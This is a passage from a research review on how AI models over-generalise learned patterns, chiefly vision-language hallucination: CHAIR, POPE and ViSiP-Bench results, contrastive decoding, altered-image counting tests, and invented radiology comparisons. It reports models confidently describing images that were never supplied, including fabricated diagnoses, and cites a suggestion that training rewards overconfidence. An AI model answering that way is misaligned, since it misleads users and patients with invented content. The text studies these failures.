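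The gap between the two scores overstates the loss of reasoning ability, because models solved some of the genuine riddles from memory. Given the first 40% of each riddle, models could complete up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word, and those that remembered more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones. Still, a stock solution to an altered puzzle is stronger evidence of an over-generalised pattern than most errors in TrapQA. The experimenters know in advance which answer the habit would produce, and a model guessing at an open question would rarely give that answer.

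### Easy questions in late 2026

The newest models seldom fail easy questions on a single try, but they are less reliable over repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try. On average, they answered all four variants correctly four times each in 85.8% of the groups.

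These models got at least one of the 16 answers right in every group, so Kelly and colleagues treat the gap as a failure to use an ability consistently. That is reasonable, though a model could succeed on one variant and lack the ability to solve another. The mistakes must also be concentrated in certain groups, because a model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes independently would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of groups (0.97¹⁶).

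As with TrapQA, selection affects the figures, because every question was one that at least one earlier model got wrong during development. Across the 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on questions about visual perception, so habit is not the main problem in this test. Additional reasoning helped much less on these questions than it did with text.

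## Objects added to image descriptions

A model that describes pictures can repeat a pattern learned from text even when the picture contradicts it. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks et al., 2018) gives the example of a model that described a photograph of a meal as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the photograph showed no fork. Researchers call this error object hallucination and have studied it for longer than any other hallucination in models that describe images. The added object usually goes with something the picture does show, as a fork goes with a plate.

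Ji and colleagues also apply their distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations to image descriptions. A fork mentioned in a description is an intrinsic hallucination if the picture clearly has none, and an extrinsic one if nobody can tell whether a fork is there, perhaps because a napkin could be hiding it.

### How the text habit carries over

Suppose a picture shows a table laid with a plate, a knife and a spoon, but no fork. A vision-language model has written "a plate with a knife and a" and now needs the next word. It uses the probability

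p(word | image, text so far)

while its language prior is

p(word | text so far)

The difference between them is what the image contributes. For two candidate words, we can write it as a factor:

odds of "fork" over "spoon" with the image = odds from the text alone × image factor

Suppose that, from the text alone, a model gives "fork" a probability of 0.90 and "spoon" 0.10 (these figures are invented), so the odds are 9 to 1 for "fork". If the image favours "spoon" by 90 to 1, the odds drop to 1 to 10 and the model will probably write "spoon". If the image favours "spoon" by only 4 to 1, the odds are 9 to 4 and "fork" keeps a probability of 69%. If the image favours neither word, the probabilities stay at 0.90 and 0.10, and the model writes what it would have written without a picture.

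Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, showed LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs. The model wrote "seven" whether or not it was given the picture.

The risk of naming an absent object can grow as a description gets longer. Each object the model names makes it more likely to name others that usually appear with it, such as "fork" after "plate" and "knife". The text also gets longer while the number of image tokens stays the same, and *Watch Closely* (2025) describes the image's share of the information falling as the model writes. Naming more objects also creates more chances for error. If each object named has a 5% chance of being absent, a description that names ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error.

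An object added to an image description becomes context for the words after it. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this by preventing a program from naming absent objects and comparing the resulting captions with its normal ones. When a normal caption included an absent object, the words after that object differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time. For example, a caption that mentioned an absent dog could go on to mention an absent frisbee.

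### The CHAIR score

To count these errors, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

If a caption of the laid table mentions a table, a plate, a knife and a fork, its CHAIRᵢ is 1/4. The score covers 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. An object counts as present if the labels or the human-written captions include it.

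In 2018, captioning programs mentioned an object that was not in the image in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions, depending on the program. One program's rate rose from 8.4% to 11.3% on images with pairs of objects that never appeared together in its training captions. Training the same program to maximise a standard measure of similarity to human captions improved its score but raised its rate of absent objects to 13.6%. Like the right-or-wrong grading that Kalai and colleagues criticise, the measure did not penalise this kind of error enough.

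To look for the cause, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict words from the preceding text alone. For the broccoli picture, the text model's top predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. When they removed parts of a captioning program one at a time, the versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the text model's predictions. Errors fitted the text model better early in training and the image model better later, apparently because the programs learned to write fluently before they learned to use the picture.

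Five years later, *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) applied CHAIR to early vision-language chatbots. LLaVA's captions averaged 64 words when it was asked for a "short caption" and 91 words when it was asked for a "brief description", and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. On average, then, an object mentioned in the longer captions was less likely to be in the image. Length is not the only influence, since MiniGPT-4 averaged 116 words and had a rate of only 9.2%.

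This sensitivity to the prompt makes CHAIR scores hard to compare between studies. Researchers still use the metric. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens.

### Random, popular and adversarial questions

Li and colleagues proposed asking about one object at a time instead. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses questions such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Each of 500 pictures has six questions, three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. There are three ways to choose the absent objects:

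- Random questions use any absent object, such as a giraffe for the laid table.
- Popular questions use the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection, such as a car.
- Adversarial questions use the absent objects that most often appear with those in the picture, such as the fork.

The table shows how often three models wrongly answered "yes" when asked about an absent object. These rates are calculated from published accuracy and recall. Li and colleagues reported those figures for the older two models, and *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported them for Qwen2.5-VL.

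| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial | Present objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% | 6–7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1% | 3% | 5% | 22% |

Qwen2.5-VL adds far fewer objects, but it also misses more of the objects that are there, so some of the improvement comes from caution. All three models make more errors on popular questions than on random ones, and still more on adversarial ones. The pictures are the same, so the choice of absent object must explain the gap. This is good evidence that models add objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture. Three other chatbots in the 2023 study answered "yes" to at least 95% of all questions, so their results provide no evidence about co-occurrence.

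Other factors may explain part of the gap. A fork is smaller than a giraffe and easier to confuse with nearby objects. Labels also miss some objects, and an image of a dinner table is more likely to contain an unlabelled fork than an unlabelled giraffe, so some answers marked wrong may be correct.

Free descriptions show a similar pattern. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the objects that four chatbots wrongly added were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables in MSCOCO, the image collection that much of the chatbots' training data came from. Li and colleagues did not change how often objects appeared together in that collection, so the evidence is weaker than in the surname experiments, where the researchers created the correlation themselves.

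### A test of language priors from October 2026

POPE assumes that every model expects the same objects. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that models agree with each other less than 80% of the time when answering questions about pictures they haven't seen. They also found that models could correctly answer over 15% of the questions in earlier tests of language priors without an image. Their own test, ViSiP-Bench, therefore measures each model against its own expectations.

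The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 list 1,200 common expectations, such as that water flows downward, and three real but unusual exceptions to each. They found or generated pictures of these exceptions and wrote 4,500 questions with four options each. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum. When asked what he wrote, most leading models say 114, the correct answer. As this example suggests, the benchmark covers language priors in general, not only absent objects.

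Each model answers every question twice, first without the picture (the blank answer) and then with it. Questions with a correct blank answer are left out of the results, because there the prior and the picture agree. For the rest, the prior adherence rate is

PAR = questions where the model repeats its blank answer / all remaining questions

A model that guesses "fork" without the picture and still answers "fork" when it can see a spoon adds to this rate. Here are the results for nine of the 24 models:

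| Model | Repeated the blank answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 28.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.4% | 65.9% |
| InternVL3.5, 38 billion parameters | 30.0% | 63.0% |
| InternVL3.5, 2 billion | 51.5% | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 37.0% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 63.2% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 72 billion | 59.5% | 32.0% |
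| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 72.1% | 21.5% |

GPT-5.5 got 30.1% of the questions wrong. On 26.0% of the questions, it gave the same wrong answer as it had without the picture, and these repeats made up about 87% of its errors. If it had picked among the three wrong options at random, only a third of its errors would have matched. It repeated its answer on 35.2% of the questions about science and mathematics and 12.1% of those about physical properties.

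In Ma and colleagues' figures, the largest model in each of the six open families repeated its blank answer less often than the smallest, by 13 to 26 percentage points. The rate rose from one size to the next only once, by 0.15 points, between the two largest InternVL3 models. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that adherence to priors does not improve with scale.

Their more limited finding about scale uses a third measure, visual information gain. This is the change in the log-odds of the correct answer when the model receives the picture, which equals the logarithm of the image factor in the fork example. Larger models had a high gain on more questions, but the number of questions with a low gain did not fall. On some questions, then, the picture hardly affects even large models.

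### Does the model fail to see?

A model may repeat the answer it gives for a blank image because its prior is too strong or because the image encoder did not detect the spoon in the picture. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to test the encoder on its own or change one cause while keeping the other fixed.

Ren and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5's encoder without its language model, on random POPE questions that the full model had got wrong. The encoder's output matched the right answer in 83% of cases, so they concluded that the language model causes most of these errors. But their precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of the cases, so most of the errors were missed objects. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time. This suggests that the encoder is the more likely cause when a model adds an object.

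They also found that LLaVA's predictions with and without the image were more similar when it was wrong. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for right ones. Either explanation would lead to this result, because an encoder that captures little of the image also leaves the prediction close to the prior.

Xu and colleagues argue for the encoder, at least when the answer is short. They changed LLaVA-1.5's encoder or its input and measured average accuracy on POPE:

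| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Stronger encoder | 86.4% |
| Weaker encoder | 82.2% |
| Lower-resolution picture | 75.1% |
| Noise added to the picture | 73.9% |

These interventions are good evidence that better vision reduces errors. They don't rule out the language prior as a cause, because the model's output depends on both the prior and the visual evidence. In the fork example, a blurred picture might reduce the evidence for "spoon" from 90:1 to 4:1. The model would then write "fork", but only because the text already favoured it.

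In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the visual evidence and the expectation separately in 124 generated scenes. Each scene contains an unexpected object and lacks an expected one, which the researchers edited out. They strengthened the visual evidence by cropping the picture around the unexpected object, and the expectation by adding to the question a sentence that contradicted the picture, with wording that ranged from "I suspect" to "I am certain". On a scale of 0 to 100, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored higher than the 7-billion version at recognising objects in cropped pictures (78 against 68) but lower at resisting the added sentences (14 against 22). However, a user's claim is a different influence from a habit learned in training, and a model may give in simply to agree with the user.

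The encoder can also over-generalise. *SHIELD* (2025) reports that encoders give too much weight to common visual patterns and can represent objects that dominated their training data even when the input is meaningless. An error that starts in the encoder may therefore still come from an over-generalised pattern, though not one learned from text.

### Visual contrastive decoding

If the language prior causes the error, subtracting it should help. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, adapted contrastive decoding to pictures. Their method, VCD, runs the model on the original picture and on a copy blurred with random noise. It then computes

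p_VCD(word) ∝ p(word | image, text)^(1+α) / p(word | noisy image, text)^α

where α sets the strength and is normally 1. The noisy copy is meant to bring out the prior. For example, as Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less likely and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green".

If the noise hides everything on the laid table, the second prediction equals the prior. With α = 1, the formula then applies the image factor twice, which can correct a strong prior but also amplifies the encoder's mistakes. If the picture favours "spoon" by 4 to 1, the odds of "fork" fall from 9 × 1/4 = 9/4 to 9 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 9/16, and "spoon" becomes the likelier word. But if the encoder mistakes the spoon for a fork and favours "fork" by 2 to 1, the odds of "fork" rise from 18 to 36.

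Like CoDA, VCD discards improbable words. It drops any word with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one, so it cannot correct an error if the model gives the wrong word more than ten times the probability of the right one.

In the original tests, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on MSCOCO pictures from 83.3% to 87.7% on random questions and from 79.0% to 80.9% on adversarial ones. The adversarial gain came from the model missing fewer objects, but the published figures imply that its wrong "yes" answers about absent objects increased from 15% to 22%. For InstructBLIP, these wrong answers fell from 27% to 20%.

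Yin, Si and Wang (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that such gains have nothing to do with hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 answers "no" too often on some sets of pictures, and VCD pushes it towards "yes". On random questions, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the question raised it by 0.5. On adversarial questions, VCD lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. When the model samples its answers, much of the gain comes from discarding unlikely words, which makes the result close to greedy decoding. With greedy decoding, VCD raised the share of free descriptions with an added object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

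This is strong evidence against using POPE accuracy alone to judge the method. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, still describes contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination. On Qwen2.5-VL, Xu and colleagues measured gains of only 0.3 to 0.9 points on POPE. VCD did better on ViSiP-Bench, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 51.3% to 55.5%. A bias towards "yes" cannot explain that gain, since the questions have four options. *ClearSight* (2025) lists slower output and less coherent text as drawbacks, the latter because the language prior also keeps sentences fluent.

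### Training against language priors

Developers can also train the model to rely less on its priors. Ma and colleagues compared three ways of doing this on Qwen3-VL-8B. One, which they call Post-hoc, penalises answers to which the model assigns a high probability when given an empty image. NaPO trains the model to prefer answers based on the picture over answers based on the prior. Their own method, MAPS, finds expectations to which the model gives a probability above 90%, uses Claude to write 20 true sentences about exceptions to each, and fine-tunes the model on those sentences.

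The last two columns show accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images in academic subjects, and RealWorldQA, which uses ordinary photographs.

| Method | Repeated the blank answer | Correct on ViSiP-Bench | MMMU-Pro | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42.7% | 51.3% | 55.9% | 71.5% |
| VCD | 39.2% | 55.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Post-hoc | 32.1% | 61.9% | 41.9% | 53.1% |
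| NaPO | 37.1% | 57.3% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| MAPS | 35.1% | 59.0% | 56.8% | 71.7% |

Post-hoc reduced adherence to priors the most but lowered scores by 14 points on MMMU-Pro and 18 on RealWorldQA. Models use priors to interpret most pictures, and this method weakens useful priors along with harmful ones. MAPS caused almost no such loss. On six other models, it reduced the rate of repeated blank answers by 3 to 8 points and changed no general score by more than 0.9 points.

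MAPS also provides evidence in the dispute over what causes these errors. It trains on sentences without pictures, so it cannot have improved the image encoder, yet the model's answers matched the pictures more often after training. At least some of the errors must therefore depend on the language model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the training sentences and the test both consist of exceptions to common expectations, and the model may have learned to favour unusual answers. Ma and colleagues did not test whether MAPS reduces the number of absent objects mentioned in free descriptions.

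Xu and colleagues instead make small changes to a photograph until the model's answer about an object flips, then fine-tune the model to tell the original from the altered copy. LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on POPE rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, but only to 84.9% when they used captions with invented objects in place of the altered pictures. The newer Qwen2.5-VL improved from 86.4% to 87.7% on adversarial questions. It missed fewer of the objects present, but its wrong "yes" answers about absent objects roughly doubled, from 5% to 10%.

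## Answers about altered and missing images

When a vision-language model answers that a chicken in a photograph has two legs, it may have counted them, or it may have recognised a chicken and repeated a fact from its training. Adding a third leg to the photograph can distinguish the two, because a model has to count to answer "three". Researchers have also removed the photograph to see how the model answers without it. In medicine, some models compare a patient's X-ray with an earlier one they were not given.

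### Animals with an extra leg

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed altered pictures of familiar things to five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The pictures included 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. The researchers also added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, changed the number of stars or stripes on flags, and removed or replaced one piece on a chessboard. Most questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", gave no hint of the usual number.

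All five models scored 100% at naming the subject of unaltered pictures and counting its parts. They averaged 17.05% on the altered pictures, where 75.70% of their answers matched what someone would expect without looking closely.

| What the researchers altered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of legs on an animal | 2.1% |
| Rows or columns of a game board | 2.3% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
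| Stars or stripes on a flag | 9.3% |
| One cell in a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Pieces on a chessboard | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% |

The illusions raise the average because they come with yes-or-no questions and about half are unaltered. Without them, the average is 11.4%. Roughly nine in ten wrong answers were the expected one.

The researchers invented the patterned grids, so the models cannot have learned the right number for each cell in training. The number of shapes in a cell depends on its distance from the edge, except in one cell that breaks the rule. In 43% of their answers, the models gave the number that the rule predicts for that cell, extending a pattern from the picture itself.

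Low accuracy alone could just mean that the models are poor at perceiving images. Some of the pictures are hard, and people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. The match with the usual number is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers added only one leg, and a model that counts the legs but misses one will also give the usual number.

A second experiment helps with this problem. When Vo and colleagues removed the background or replaced it with something very different, accuracy rose from 17% to 38%, and the share of expected answers fell from 76% to 35%. The models had the same things to count but fewer cues to what they were looking at. Part of the gain may still come from details such as legs being easier to see against a plain background.

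### Newer models and larger changes

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of one part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, mostly with reasoning switched off. The models chose from four numbers and averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on the altered ones.

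The models chose the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The usual number made up 77% of the errors, compared with the third expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Many of the alterations change the count by more than one, so a slight miscount explains these errors less well than it explains those in the 2025 test.

Guessing among four options already scores 25%, and Alzahrani and colleagues kept most of the numbers small, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% does not show progress. In another test, *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 counted correctly in 93.2% of the original pictures and 15.1% of the altered ones. It gave the usual number for 84.5% of the altered pictures. The effect varied a lot by subject, and on industrial pictures GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

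The models in *CounterCount* gave the usual number more often when the researchers had removed something from the image (64–67% of the time) than when they had added something (22–36%). Ambiguity about what to count cannot explain much of this, although some of the answers might be defensible, since a dog with three visible legs probably has a fourth that the camera missed. When the researchers told the models that some images were altered and to count only what they saw, accuracy rose by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

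Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question also left accuracy almost unchanged, so the picture must be enough to trigger the expectation. This doesn't show that the knowledge comes from the visual side of the model, as Alzahrani and colleagues infer, because a model can recognise a parrot by sight and then use a fact about parrots that it learned from text. Vo and colleagues found that writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Neither test can determine whether the models learned the usual number from text or from pictures, but the over-generalisation is the same in both cases.

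### Whether the models can see the change

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time. The encoders' output therefore contains information about the extra leg. This does not prove that the language model can use that information, because only the classifier was trained for exactly this task.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found a way to test the language model too. Before asking about a three-legged peacock, they put worked examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the correct number of legs given. They mixed ordinary and altered pictures and balanced the answers where possible, so that the model could not score higher just by copying the most frequent answer. Besides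 counting, they tested colours, the shapes of road signs, and the direction and position of objects.

With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters) gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The examples changed neither the test picture nor the model's parameters. The larger models must therefore have been able to use the visual evidence already, and on many questions an expectation had overridden it.

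Wang and colleagues explain this with two routes to an answer, much like the competing paths in Hu and colleagues' account of the car wash question:

P(right) = P(recall) × P(right | recall) + P(count) × P(right | count)

Suppose a model counts the legs in only 20% of pictures and otherwise recalls the animal's usual number, and that its counts are right 90% of the time (invented figures). Recall always fails on a three-legged peacock, so the model is right 18% of the time. If the examples raise the share of counting to 50%, accuracy rises to 45%. On ordinary peacocks, where recall always works, the same change lowers accuracy from 98% to 95%. The real models showed both effects. On counting, the two larger ones gained about 30 points on altered animals and lost 6 to 7 on ordinary ones, presumably because they miscounted some legs that they had previously got right from memory.

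Poor vision remains part of the explanation. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL gained little from examples, and the 8-billion version got worse at judging the direction of objects in altered pictures. Vo and colleagues also found that worked examples with altered animals did not help. The two studies used different models and examples, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

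### Answers about deleted images

A model that relies on its expectations when a picture contradicts them may also answer when there is no picture. In *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI reports removing every image from the prompts of CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models can learn to be overconfident about uncertain answers because training rewards it, which is close to Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading. GPT-5's lower rate shows that a developer can largely prevent the error, at least on questions like these.

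Other tests give much higher rates for models of the same generation. For *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, from X-rays to number plates, and sent them to models without any image. They call it a mirage when a model describes the absent image with no sign of doubt. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt also included an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90–100% for most models.

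The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Like the guessed birthdays, these answers have the right form, but nothing determines their content.

The mirage rate may be somewhat too high, because the judge, GPT-5, only checked whether an answer mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt. Any other answer counted as a mirage, even if it described no image. Asadi and colleagues ran their main tests through the developer interfaces. In the ordinary chat apps, the models pointed out the missing image more often, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1".

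Gemini 3 Pro tended to diagnose disease from medical images that were missing. The researchers asked it 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image, such as a brain scan or a photo of a mole, without providing the image. It often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered these responses. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. An invented diagnosis could therefore alarm a patient whose photo failed to upload.

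Asadi and colleagues suspect that models answer questions about missing images because they were trained jointly on images and text. In training, a model is given an image and a question and has to produce the answer, and it receives the same reward if it works out the answer from the question alone. Almost every such question comes with an image, so the model has little opportunity to learn what to do without one. If this explanation is right, the model is over-generalising a learned pattern of answering, but the researchers did not test the explanation by training models with different shares of missing images.

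### Benchmarks that models can pass without images

Models can also score well on image benchmarks without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six benchmarks with and without the pictures or videos and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The table shows two of them on three benchmarks, MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The accuracy figures for tests without images come from published counts of correct answers.

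| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | With images, after removing questions that models could answer without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
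| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

These counts do not fully support the paper's claim that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% right without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The mirage score also includes lucky guesses. Picking one of four options at random would score 25% on MMMU-Pro, a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images.

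Still, every figure in the second column is well above chance, so the questions contain clues. To test how well a model could score using only such clues, the researchers trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On unseen test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The patterns it learned hold throughout the benchmark, so it would be over-generalising only if it applied them elsewhere, for example if someone gave it a real patient's X-ray to interpret.

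The remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This eliminated about three quarters of each benchmark in the table. Some of those questions were probably sound. If three models guessed independently among five options, B-Clean would remove about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³) because at least one model guessed correctly.

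On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. One possible reason is that B-Clean leaves only questions the model answered incorrectly without the image. A model that keeps repeating those answers when it gets the image will do worse than chance.

### Earlier X-rays that nobody supplied

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with the patient's previous one, so their reports contain phrases such as "unchanged" or "compared to the prior study". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) describes how a model trained on these reports without the earlier scans learns to write the phrases anyway. A model that has seen only one X-ray has no basis for writing "Heart size is unchanged". The sentence also doesn't tell the doctor whether the heart is enlarged, which the doctor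 needs to know.

The pattern is very common in the training text. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched about 227,000 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, for 18 words that signal a comparison. They found at least one in 76.3% of the reports. This figure somewhat overstates how many reports make comparisons, because "change" can also refer to a condition, as in "degenerative changes in the spine".

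They then trained a small language model to delete the comparisons, which reduced the number of signal words by 68%, and retrained a report-writing system on the edited text. They say its reports contained far fewer references to earlier scans but give no rate. The result also shows little about what models learn, because the system picks the existing report or sentences that best match the X-ray instead of composing its own. Deleting a phrase from the collection therefore stops the system from using it.

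Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, studied a vision-language model that writes its own text. They had GPT-4 remove the comparisons from 19,806 reports and tried two ways of using the result. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to write the edited reports. Preference training uses each edited report together with its original and minimises

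loss = −ln σ(β × (change for edited report − change for original))

where each change is in the log-probability the model gives that report, relative to the model before this training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the edited report becomes more likely relative to the original. In two versions, the lines without comparisons counted for half or not at all.

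| Further training | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error (experts, 33 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 52% | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 56% | 61% |
| Preference training, all lines equal | 0.42 | 27% | 64% |
| Preference training, other lines count half | 0.28 | 21% | 85% |
| Preference training, other lines ignored | 0.39 | 25% | 70% |

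Preference training reduced the false comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The version with the fewest of these had the most major errors in the expert review, although 33 cases are too few to compare the versions precisely. The counts in the first two columns come from a word search, which finds slightly more comparisons than radiologists do.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner data alone cannot solve the problem. Their counts suggest a simpler explanation: the edited reports still had so many comparisons that ordinary fine-tuning had little chance to teach the model anything different. GPT-4 missed about 40% of the comparisons, and the researchers had chosen reports with especially many of them. The edited reports contained about 1.17 lines with comparisons each, hardly fewer than the 1.34 that the model wrote before any further training.

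Better-filtered text seems to help more. *RA-RRG* (2025) presents a system that works with key phrases extracted from reports. The word "prior" appeared in 0.98% of the reports it generated, compared with 7.70% and 24.31% for two systems trained on whole sentences, including sentences about earlier studies. Two physicians still found unsupported comparisons in the reports they assessed for *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026).

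### Whether the user implied that an image existed

Asking what an X-ray shows implies that there is one, so a model that describes a missing X-ray may be going along with a false premise, as it might with any other mistaken claim by a user. This objection applies to most missing-image tests. All 200 questions in *MIRAGE* presuppose an image, and in the diagnosis test the prompt stated that one was attached. Compliance could also explain the rise to 90–100% when the instructions mentioned visual evidence.

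The benchmark scores have a related weakness, because the prompts on the multiple-choice tests required the models to select an answer. These scores show that the questions contain clues, but they are poor evidence that a model would answer when free to abstain.

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues removed the false premise by telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. They conclude that a model acting as if it has an image can draw on patterns that it does not use when it is told to guess. But accuracy may also have fallen because the instruction to guess led the model to put less work into its answers.

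The objection doesn't apply to neutral questions about altered pictures, because there is a picture and the question contains no false claim about it. The leg-counting questions in both the 2025 test and *CounterCount* are neutral in this way. A yes-or-no version, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", isn't quite neutral, because it suggests the usual number. The models in the 2025 test answered 25% of these yes-or-no questions correctly on altered pictures.

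Another design compares the model's answers to the same question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison to label answers as mirage-like, but treats the label only as a proxy. Two answers may match because both are right, even if the model used the image for one of them. Ma and colleagues' ViSiP-Bench avoids this problem by leaving out questions that the model can answer correctly without the image.

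Asking for a report on a single X-ray can test whether a model invents comparisons, because the request does not imply an earlier scan. But the prompts in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment also included the original report's "comparison" section where there was one. Radiologists use that section to list earlier exams, so some of the false comparisons may have come from the prompt. A stricter test would supply only the new X-ray and count the comparisons again.

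## Longer reasoning and weaker use of the image

A reasoning chain can help a vision-language model solve a geometry problem, but a model trained to write long chains may describe pictures less accurately. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight such models with Qwen2.5-VL, the open model their developers had started from. They used five benchmarks that mostly test whether a model sees what is in a picture. At both sizes, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the reasoning models did worse overall than the original. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. (This team is not the one that compared definitions of hallucination.)

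All eight models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Those that were first fine-tuned on written examples of reasoning did worst.

This comparison does not show that long reasoning chains caused the decline. The reasoning models had also received extra training, in some cases mostly on mathematics. Further training can damage a model's existing abilities, as the experiments with invented place names showed. Liu and colleagues did not retrain any models, and they concede that their conclusions about training data are only observational.

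### Varying the length of the chain

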